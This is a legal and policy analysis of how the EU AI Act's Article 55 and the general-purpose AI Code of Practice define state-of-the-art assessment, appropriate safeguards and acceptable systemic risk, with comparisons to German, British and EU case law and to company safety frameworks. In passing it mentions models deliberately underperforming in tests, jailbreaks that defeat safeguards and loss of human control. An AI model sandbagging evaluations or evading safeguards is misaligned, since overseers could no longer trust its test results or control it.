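Article 9 applies to "high-risk AI systems", and a general-purpose model is a component that developers build into systems, not a system itself. Article 1 of the Act lists the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models separately. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific provisions for general-purpose AI, and the Council and Parliament added them during the negotiations.

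If a software company builds a hiring tool on a large language model, it must comply with Article 9 for the tool, and the model's developer must comply with Article 55 for the model. If the developer builds the tool itself, it has both duties. In the first case, Article 25 also requires the developer to agree in writing to give the software company the information and technical access it needs to comply.

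An official would struggle to fill the gap in Article 55 with Article 9's test, because much of Article 9 depends on the system's intended purpose. The provider estimates the risks of using the system for that purpose and of foreseeable misuse, then tests the system against thresholds that suit that purpose. The maker of a hiring tool can do this, but a model that writes code, translates poetry and answers medical questions has no single purpose.

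Rather oddly, a company that makes a hiring tool will be expressly required to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while a company whose model might help someone cause mass casualties has only a duty to "mitigate" risks, with no explanation of what that requires.

### Three routes to compliance

The Act leaves most of the explanation to other documents. Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply: the Code, a European harmonised standard, or "alternative adequate means" of their own, which the Commission assesses. Only compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity.

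The Omnibus confirmed that the Code has limited legal effect. Article 56(6) had allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal implementing act, and the Omnibus removed that power. According to its preamble, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

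The drafting was untidy. Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. The preamble says that providers should be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, which is the sensible way to read "approved" now. But it cites Article 54(2) as authority and presumably means Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns the representatives that non-EU providers must appoint.

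Harmonised standards for general-purpose models are further off, and there is no sign that one is close to publication. The delays that led to the Omnibus concerned standards for high-risk systems, and the new standards it tells the Commission to request are also for those systems. The Omnibus does not mention standards for general-purpose models. For now, a provider cannot obtain a presumption of compliance with Article 55.

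A standard would also raise a problem for signatories of the Code, who may rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published". The presumption extends only to the obligations that the standard covers. If the first standard dealt with model evaluation, the part of Article 55 that already calls for standardised methods, a provider that followed it would gain a presumption on evaluation but none on mitigation. Read literally, the Article would also stop the provider from relying on the Code for mitigation, even though no standard would yet cover it. A better reading is that a standard displaces the Code only for the obligations it covers, but the text does not include that limit.

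## How does the Code of Practice use "state of the art", "appropriate" and "acceptable"?

The Code requires providers to use state-of-the-art methods to assess how dangerous a model is, but only "appropriate" safeguards to reduce that danger. A provider may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable", and each provider writes its own criteria for acceptability. No provision lets a provider refuse a safeguard just because it is expensive, although several reduce the burden in other ways.

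### From best practice to the state of the art

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines "best practice" and "state of the art" in its glossary. "Best practice" is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk at a given time. The "state of the art" goes beyond that, to the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. The glossary also allows for "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art.

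Suppose providers use a written exam to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and they all regard the exam as the best available test. The exam is then best practice. If researchers show that the danger appears more clearly when volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help, those trials are probably the state of the art, even if no provider runs them yet.

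Best practice in this sense is the ordinary standard of the industry, so it resembles what HSE calls good practice. But a British industry's usual methods become good practice only when HSE recognises them, whereas the Code's definition requires only that providers accept a method. Companies had already written down many such methods before the Code was final. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared companies' documents with a draft of the Code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures. A passage in a policy does not prove that the company follows it, or that competitors consider the method the best one.

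Under the Code, a measure is "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer.

In an argument about a further safeguard, an official can say that the provider must do everything necessary, and the provider can say that it need do no more than that. Whether the safeguard is necessary depends on its purpose, and under Commitment 5, safety mitigations exist to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable. A second monitoring system is therefore necessary if the risks would be unacceptable without it, and probably not if they are already acceptable.

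### When a less advanced method is enough

The preamble places "appropriate" towards the upper levels. In recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception depends entirely on the risk, so a provider cannot use it by showing that the better method would cost ten times as much or delay the launch.

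The exception suits assessment better than mitigation. If a model fails the simplest hacking exercises even with every tool and hint testers can give it, the provider may not need to test it on an elaborate simulated company network to conclude that it cannot break into a real one. A filter or monitoring system rarely rules out a risk conclusively, because somebody may find a way around it. A provider that wants to use a less advanced safeguard will therefore have to rely on the word "often" instead.

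"Often" implies that in some cases less than the state of the art is enough, but the recital does not identify them. Recital (i) helps somewhat, because it calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. An older safeguard that works as well as the newest one would fit that aim, but one that saves money and works less well would not, unless the risk was acceptable with it in place.

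### What each word applies to

The numbered measures are more specific than the recital about which tasks call for the state of the art.

| Task | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating the Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how the provider manages systemic risk | At least state of the art |
| Evaluating the model | At least state of the art |
| Modelling how the model could lead to harm | At least state of the art |
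| Estimating the probability and severity of harm | At least state of the art |
| Elicitation (drawing out everything the model can do during tests) | At least state of the art |
| Testing whether safeguards work | At least state of the art |
| Describing scenarios for each risk | Appropriate |
| Setting risk tiers and safety margins | Appropriate |
| Safety mitigations | Appropriate |
| Security mitigations | Appropriate |
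| Monitoring the model after release | Appropriate |

Under the Code, testers must get at least as much out of the model as the people likely to misuse it could, and must minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also have enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is exempt or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. A provider asked to delay a release by two months for outside testing could point out that 20 business days is about half that, though the figure is a minimum.

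Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, is much looser. Its examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring users' requests and the model's answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and opening access in stages. It does not rank these or specify which models need them. The provider has to choose appropriate mitigations, which at a minimum means "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions). The provider also has to consider how it will release the model, because a filter on its own servers does not protect a model that anyone can download and run elsewhere.

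The strictest wording therefore applies more to assessing risk than to reducing it. Article 55 has the same emphasis, since it requires the "state of the art" only for evaluation. A provider with state-of-the-art tests and an ordinary filter could comply with both parts of the Code if the remaining risk was acceptable.

The difference is smaller in practice because the tests of safeguards must also be state of the art. A provider has to check whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more its decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard. An old filter that couldn't stop a new kind of jailbreak would fail the test, and the provider would need a better one.

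An official could also argue that the safeguards must be state of the art because the Framework must be, and the Framework must describe the safeguards planned for each level of risk. But that reading would make "appropriate" in Measure 5.1 almost redundant. The Framework also describes those safeguards only at a high level, and its quality depends on many other things, such as how the provider decides when to test.

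Even the strict wording about evaluation leaves providers a good deal of freedom. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to work out which measures qualify as state of the art. One result, described in GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, is that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats to evaluate biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. They also pay less consistent attention to special arrangements, such as trusted-user access programmes, than to the standard public release.

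### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 set out the decision in stages:

1. For each systemic risk, the provider defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. It explains in its Framework how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It also has to justify why this method ensures that they are.
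3. It evaluates the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
4. It compares the results with its criteria, leaving a safety margin.
5. It proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

The Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

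The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that testers have underestimated the model, that the model may become more capable after the assessment, or that users may learn to defeat a safeguard. Suppose a provider's tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can break into half of a set of simulated company networks. Once a model reaches that tier, the provider's Framework allows access only to customers it has vetted. The model breaks into 45% of the networks, but the provider has set a margin of ten percentage points in case its testers missed something. Because the result is within that margin, the provider must treat the tier as reached, introduce the vetting and assess the risk again before release.

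Measure 4.2 covers the development and use of a model as well as its release, and the glossary defines "use" to include use by the provider itself. Signatories must also act in advance if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The Framework must therefore include the provider's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Such forecasts were a main topic at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

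The Code does not define "acceptable". Its glossary defines acceptance criteria circularly, as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. Providers also do not have to estimate risk in numbers. The Code allows a score such as "moderate" or "critical", which a provider could not put into HSE's formula for comparing cost with safety benefit.

A provider might try to include cost in its own criteria by borrowing the Offshore Safety Directive's definition and calling a risk acceptable once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but gives it little support. For the four specified risks, the provider must define its tiers by the model's capabilities, and may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The provider must also justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and the high cost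 of a safeguard does not reduce the risk of going without it.

Some companies have tried to include competitors' behaviour in their safety frameworks through "marginal-risk clauses". CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes these as covering cases where a provider might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk when the public already has others. When the Taskforce discussed the clauses on 17 July 2026, the AI Office insisted that providers use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) instead describes the clauses as covering decisions to advance a model's capabilities in response to competitors.

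Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competitors' conduct, so a provider can use a marginal-risk clause only as part of its criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office's position suggests that it will tolerate such clauses within limits. If several providers used them, each could cite the others' releases as a reason to accept more risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that thresholds are hard to set, especially for risks with wide effects on society, and that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions before release. The Code does not supply one. The provider gives the AI Office its reasons, normally by the time the model goes on the market, but does not have to wait for approval.

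Measure 7.2 of the Code requires signatories to describe how they decided to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a record of key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that providers do not have to disclose their judgements, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. This is too strong for signatories, but it holds better for the public, which sees at most a summary.

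### Similarly safe or safer models

A provider can avoid some of this work by comparing its model with an existing one. Appendix 2 calls the existing model a "safe reference model", and the new one "similarly safe or safer" if

- the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art; and
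- the provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. If the model qualifies on a risk, the provider does not have to have outsiders evaluate that risk before release or give independent evaluators free access afterwards. The provider must still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

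This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already been through the full assessment. But the comparison shows only that the new model is no worse than the reference model, and the Code does not always require proof that the reference model was safe. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full process, and the AI Office must have its report. A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can qualify without either, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

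Many powerful models meet the date condition. The chairs' July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market.

Suppose a provider released a model in 2024 without checking whether it could help attackers find flaws in hospital software. Nobody has reported such an attack, so the provider sees no particular reason to think the risk unacceptable. A new model with the same abilities could then be exempt from outside evaluation, although nobody established that the first was safe enough. HSE, by contrast, does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety. The benchmarks give some protection, because high scores for both models would be a reason to doubt that the old one was safe.

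Small increases in risk could also accumulate. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability over the reference model if it does not materially increase the risk. The second model can later serve as the reference for a third, and the third for a fourth, if the provider has completed a separate assessment of each. Appendix 2 does not require anyone to compare the fourth model with the first. It does require a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, which should catch some of the accumulated increase.

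If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped for the newer model. That is a long time if the status was lost because of evidence of serious danger, but Measure 4.2 would still require the provider to act in the meantime if it no longer judged the newer model's risks acceptable.

The exemption is most useful to companies that already have a suitable model. A provider needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a provider has this visibility into its own models, and into another company's model if it has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including the parameters. Without that information, a start-up would have to show that it knows enough about a rival's closed model, which would be hard to do from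 outside.

### How the burden on providers counts

Under the principle of proportionality in Recital (c), the scrutiny that a provider gives a model, and especially the detail in its documents, should match the systemic risk at that stage of the model's life. Providers need not repeat an assessment that is still valid. The recital does not mention cost, so a provider applying it to a monitoring system that costs €40 million a year would consider how serious the misuse is that the system would catch.

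Cost matters more directly under recital (f), on innovation. A provider that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should get credit for advancing the state of the art. It may therefore replace an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one that works as well, but it may not accept a small loss of safety for a large saving. The British test can allow that trade when the saving is grossly disproportionate to the loss.

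The same recital also considers how a safeguard affects the model's users. It encourages targeted methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A filter that blocked every question about viruses would be safe but make the model useless to a vaccine researcher. The recital acknowledges that a more precise filter takes greater technical effort, but still encourages that effort.

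Recital (h) allows small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", simpler ways to comply. They may put less detail in their reports on each model, give individual managers some tasks that larger companies assign to committees, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. None of this relaxes Measure 4.2 or Measure 5.1, so the Code's approach to safeguards is close to HSE's rule that a company's size and finances are irrelevant.

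Commitment 6, on security, exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Protecting the less capable model from theft would achieve little, because a thief could download the more capable one instead.

The definition of "appropriate" also omits one part of the usual EU proportionality test. "Suitable and necessary" covers the first two parts of the test in *Fedesa*, but not the third, which asks whether a measure's disadvantages are out of proportion to its aim. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) had listed all three among its drafting principles, including that a measure should not impose an excessive burden. Those principles guided the drafters in deciding what to ask of providers, so the third part's absence from the glossary does not prove that anyone meant to exclude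 burden. It does mean that a provider who considers a safeguard excessively burdensome has to rely on general EU law.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for risk, using proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a law should achieve its purpose. These principles can conflict when a safeguard is both expensive and effective. The analysis is about how a company is organised, so it only weakly supports applying proportionality to a model's safeguards.

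### What changed after the third draft

The March 2025 draft required more of safety mitigations than the final Code does. Its Commitment II.6 required them to be "proportionate and state-of-the-art", which the final Code replaced with "appropriate". The draft also required providers to reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate", but the final Code dropped the quoted phrase.

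The second change matters more for a company deciding whether to add one more safeguard. Under the draft, a provider whose risks were already acceptable would still have had to consider reducing them further, though the words "as appropriate" would have left plenty of room for argument. This resembles the British duty in HSE's tolerable region, where a company must keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements. Under the final Code, the provider can argue that its duty ends at "acceptable", and an official who wants more has to rely on recital (a).

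The security requirements changed in a similar way. The draft required state-of-the-art measures that met at least level SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which the draft treated as protection against well-resourced non-state attackers. The final version requires an "adequate" level of protection, as Article 55 does, and lets each provider define its own security goal. That goal must still cover non-state attackers, whom the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

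The final Code sets a firmer condition for proceeding than the draft did. The draft's Commitment II.5 had providers compare a model's risks with their criteria to "inform" the decision to proceed, but under Measure 4.2 of the final Code they will proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The final text also dropped the draft's explanation that the comparison should ensure proportionality between the risks and their mitigations.

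The reference model appeared in the draft as a "safe originator model". *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's comments on the draft, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work for derived models. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and build new ones from them. The final Code does not require a new model to derive from the reference model, only to compare well with it.

The text also became shorter, from the 16 safety and security commitments that the European Commission announced in the third draft to ten in the final chapter. When the chairs published the final chapter, they mentioned difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints but did not explain why the standard for mitigations had changed. One possible reason is that Article 55 does not require state-of-the-art mitigations, so a code that required them would have gone beyond the words of the Act.

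### Whether the Code has changed since July 2025

The Code still has its original text. The European Commission lists no later version on its page for the Code, and its October 2026 analysis of Commitment 8 uses the July 2025 numbering.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says the Code will be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The chairs had asked for regular reviews and, in very rare cases, emergency updates. The Commission will share any new version with existing signatories and invite them to sign it, but they will not be bound by it automatically.

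The AI Office can also influence what the Code requires without changing its text, because under recital (i) signatories are to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. Progress in research can change the requirements too, because signatories must review their Frameworks at least once a year and keep them at least state of the art. If better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on an earlier finding that a model's risks were acceptable, the provider must update its report, even though the model is already on the market.

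## Who decides what the state of the art is, and can it be set too low?

Neither the AI Act nor the Code names anyone to decide what the state of the art is. Each provider makes the first judgement, the AI Office can dispute it, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision if the dispute reached it. The standard can end up too low because the companies that have to meet it also develop many of the methods that define it.

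### Why the companies' habits matter

Few organisations can test a frontier model before its release. The developer has the model, the computing power and the staff who trained it, and an outside researcher normally needs the developer's permission.

Companies also wrote the first safety frameworks. By November 2025, at least 12 had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A study cited in the report found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' parameters.

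Suppose six providers test their models' hacking skills by allowing two hours for each task. A university group then shows that the same models solve far more tasks when allowed two days for each. If the industry's habits define the standard, a two-hour test still meets it. No provider has much reason to switch first, since the longer test costs more and is more likely to reveal a danger that delays a launch.

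Under the Code, the two-hour test is only best practice, and the university's result should count towards the state of the art.

The Commission used a less demanding definition when it asked the European standards bodies to write standards for AI. It described the state of the art as something "accepted as good practice in technology", which need not include research still at an experimental stage. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, uses that definition and labels some of the safeguards it lists "experimental".

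Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the Commission's definition vague to the point of being circular, because it does not settle whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. If the drafters of a harmonised standard for general-purpose models worked from the lower definition, a provider could switch from the Code to the standard and do less. The provider would also be in a stronger legal position, because a harmonised standard would give it a presumption of conformity, which the Code cannot.

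### Kalkar and the three grades

German law has separate names for these levels. The best-known account of them is in the Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a nuclear fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of it sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology.

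The Constitutional Court upheld the Act and distinguished three standards that a legislature can choose between. German worker-safety law still uses this scale, and *Standardization and the state of the art*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, explains the first two standards in more detail.

| Grade | What it refers to | Drawback or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
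| Generally recognised rules of technology | Solutions that practitioners have tried in the field and most of them accept | Lags behind new technology |
| State of the art | Advanced processes, preferably with comparable ones already proven in the field; general acceptance is unnecessary | Authorities and courts find it harder to establish the facts |
| State of science and technology | Current scientific knowledge as well as technology | Demands the most effort to keep up with research |

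The Code's "best practice" resembles the lowest German grade, since both depend on acceptance within the trade. Its "state of the art" shares a name with the middle grade, *Stand der Technik*, but the Code's reference to the forefront of research puts it nearer the top grade. A German lawyer who applied the German definitions to the Code would therefore probably set the standard too low. German law does not control the meaning of EU terms, but the three grades help clarify which level someone means.

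The German Constitutional Court also considered who should decide what such phrases mean. When a legislature leaves a term undefined, the authorities and, if someone sues, the courts have to make up the "regulatory deficit". The court accepted this because it thought that rigid rules would hold back technical progress and safety, and that avoiding this was worth some legal uncertainty.

Their solution works best when an authority examines the plant before anyone may build it. The AI Office does not license models, so if nobody there questions a provider's view of the state of the art, that view prevails.

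### The most advanced knowledge, if it was accessible

The Court of Justice has interpreted a similar phrase in the law on defective products. Under a 1985 directive, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. It has a defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation did not make it possible to discover the defect.

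Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 worded the defence differently, making it depend on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. In Case C-300/95, *Commission v United Kingdom*, the Commission argued that this wording let a producer avoid liability by showing it had taken its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability into liability for negligence.

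In its 1997 judgment, the European Court of Justice held that the directive's defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", and not on the safety practices of the producer's industry or on what the producer knew.

The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. Advocate General Tesauro had given the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in a local Chinese-language journal that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read. The Court left national courts to decide whether knowledge was accessible.

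The Commission lost anyway, for much the same reason as in 2007. It had started with six complaints and dropped five. On the sixth, it picked out a few words of the British Act without showing that they led to the wrong result. It cited no British judgment that read them as it did, and the Act itself required courts to interpret it in line with the directive. Unlike in 2007, the Court explained what the EU rule meant before it dismissed the case, so this judgment is better authority on the substance.

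Product liability law determines who pays after an injury and does not specify which tests an AI provider must run. But the 1997 judgment shows that EU law can hold a company to knowledge its whole industry ignores. If one of the six providers had to rely on this defence after the university had published its results, it could not justify its two-hour test by pointing to the other five.

The defence concerns only whether a producer could have discovered a defect. A company that knew its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice could not use the defence to argue that nobody yet knew how to prevent this. The judgment is therefore more relevant to how well a provider looks for risks than to how well it reduces them. Looking for risks is also where the Code most often requires the state of the art.

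Accessibility is harder to judge for AI than for most products, because some of the best methods may exist only inside companies. Suppose one provider invents a better test for deception and keeps it secret. Its competitors can fairly say that they had no access to the test, though the inventor presumably cannot. The accessibility condition protects competitors from being unfairly held to methods they couldn't use, but it also means that companies could keep the standard low by publishing less.

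The Code's definition of the state of the art has no accessibility condition. One recital in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* mentions the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but does not require providers to share them.

A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and keeps the defence, and its preamble refers, as the Court did, to the most advanced accessible knowledge. It also extends the relevant period to cover the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control. If a provider runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it, a defect that nobody could have found at launch may become discoverable six months later, and the provider could then lose the defence. Member states may still withhold the defence, within limits.

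### A proposal for outside validation

In spring 2026, Eder and sixteen colleagues proposed a way to determine the state of the art under the Code. Their memo came from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They had discussed an early version with experts on AI and other high-risk fields at a workshop in October 2025.

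They argue that, because the glossary defines best practice by what providers accept, a standard that goes beyond it needs some other kind of validation. They would seek this from the wider community of experts, including academics, civil society and independent specialists. Anyone, including a provider, could advance the state of the art if the evidence stood up to peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts.

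A method would have to pass three tests:

- **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt it with existing technology. The inventor need not publish everything if disclosure would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality.** It must offer the best balance between effectiveness and burden. If the risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more demanding method despite the extra cost.
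- **Verifiability.** People other than the provider must be able to check the evidence for it.

Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to run the process. It would start when someone identified gaps in current methods, for instance after a new risk emerged. Companies and outside researchers would then submit possible solutions through a secure channel. The AI Office would decide which of these met the three tests, with help where necessary from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the AI Act. It would record the results in a "SOTA Register" and restrict access to sensitive details.

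The university's two-day hacking test would probably do well, because a provider can run it with existing technology and another laboratory can repeat it. The argument would be about whether the extra information justified the cost.

Cost therefore becomes relevant again under the proportionality test. Suppose there are three tests for dangerous biological knowledge. One costs €100,000 and catches 60% of the dangerous models in a trial, another costs €1 million and catches 90%, and the last costs €2 million and catches 80%. The €2 million test can be ruled out because the €1 million test is cheaper and catches more. Choosing between the other two means deciding whether catching another 30% of the dangerous models is worth €900,000. For biological weapons, the precautionary principle should favour the €1 million test.

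The Code's definition of the state of the art does not mention burden, but the memo counts cost as part of the standard, as the emissions directive does. That is a sensible way to run a register, but a provider could then use the same expense twice, first to argue that a method is not the state of the art, and then to argue that general EU law does not require something so costly. The AI Office would need to prevent that. It would also have to decide how far to favour safety, because the three tests contain nothing like the British requirement of gross disproportion.

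Outside experts are a small and closely connected group. Two of the memo's authors, Bruno Galizzi and Henry Papadatos, also worked on the 2025 assessment of company frameworks described below, and a third, Robert Trager, served on the review panel for the 2026 assessment. Such overlap is normal in a young field and does not make their judgement unsound, but it is a good reason for a public authority to make the final assessment and publish its reasons.

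### The AI Office and HSE

In Britain, HSE already has much of the role that the memo proposes for the AI Office, because it has the power to recognise good practice. But HSE uses that power in mature industries, where companies have used the same kinds of valves and scaffolding for decades and there is a record of how they fail. The AI Office would often have to judge a method that is only a few months old and is meant to prevent a kind of accident that has never happened.

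The register would also have less legal weight than HSE's Approved Codes of Practice, because it would not shift the burden of proof onto a company that ignored it. The AI Office could apply the register to the Code's signatories through its guidance, but other providers have not agreed to follow that guidance.

British inspectors should not enforce a new and better method until HSE has recognised it. The EU Code's duty to use at least the state of the art for certain tasks applies without such recognition, and the register would only record what the state of the art was. But if companies treated the register as complete, a better method would become optional until the AI Office listed it, and the standard would again lag behind research.

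The EU already has a similar process for industrial pollution, the "Seville Process", which produces the conclusions on best available techniques. *Seville Process*, by BDI, the main federation of German industry, describes this as establishing the state of the art. The process shows that companies can contribute their knowledge without making the decision alone. Copying it for AI would be difficult because a test for a frontier model can go out of date much faster than a glass furnace.

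All of this needs expert staff. In July 2025 the Code's chairs recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. They also wanted a separate unit to follow the frontier of AI development, because the existing staff had so many urgent deadlines that no one was responsible for doing so.

### What the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the written commitments of twelve companies. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, taken from a proposal that adapts practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

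The companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with OpenAI at 33%. The paper also calculates what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Highest company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
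| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The difference between 18% and 54% gives a rough idea of how much depends on the definition of the state of the art. A standard based on what companies usually promise would be near 18%, while one based on their best promises combined would be near 54%, which none of the twelve would meet. Even 54% is a long way from the full benchmark.

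These percentages measure written commitments, not how much risk each company removes, so a company with good safeguards and a brief document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Their benchmark is deliberately ambitious and differs from the Code, so a low score does not prove a breach. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

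On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. For example, G42 commits to annual external audits, and NVIDIA to regular safety drills. The authors suggest that these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to keep them. If the AI Office compared only the five leading developers, it would miss some of the strongest written commitments.

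Companies also sometimes withdraw commitments. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research compared with the 2020–2024 rate, with a doubling as an example. The next version refers only to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. By then, xAI's Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

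If company practice defined the state of the art, each of these changes would lower it slightly. Under the Code's definition, a useful method should still count after companies stop using it. An early OpenAI framework included a workstream to look for new categories of risk. By the time of the study, nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. But researchers had published methods for this search, and an official could cite them to show that the state of the art had not declined.

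The Code requires signatories to keep a changelog that describes how and why they updated their Framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral pause promise from its framework and explained its reasons publicly and at length. An explanation lets the AI Office see what changed, but the Office still has to decide whether the new version is good enough.

A more recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. They averaged their grades, with these results for safety frameworks:

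| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but that some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did.

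Mistral has signed the Code, but its F grade does not show that it breached the Code. The institute told Mistral to publish a full safety framework, whereas the Code requires signatories to give their Frameworks to the AI Office and lets them keep much of the content from the public.

The two assessments rank some companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, because they gave credit for explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's framework left more to the company's discretion. The Future of Life Institute's panel looked at conduct as well as documents, and put Google DeepMind ahead. Somebody has to resolve such disagreements between outside experts before their assessments can affect what the law requires.

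### When the best available method is not enough

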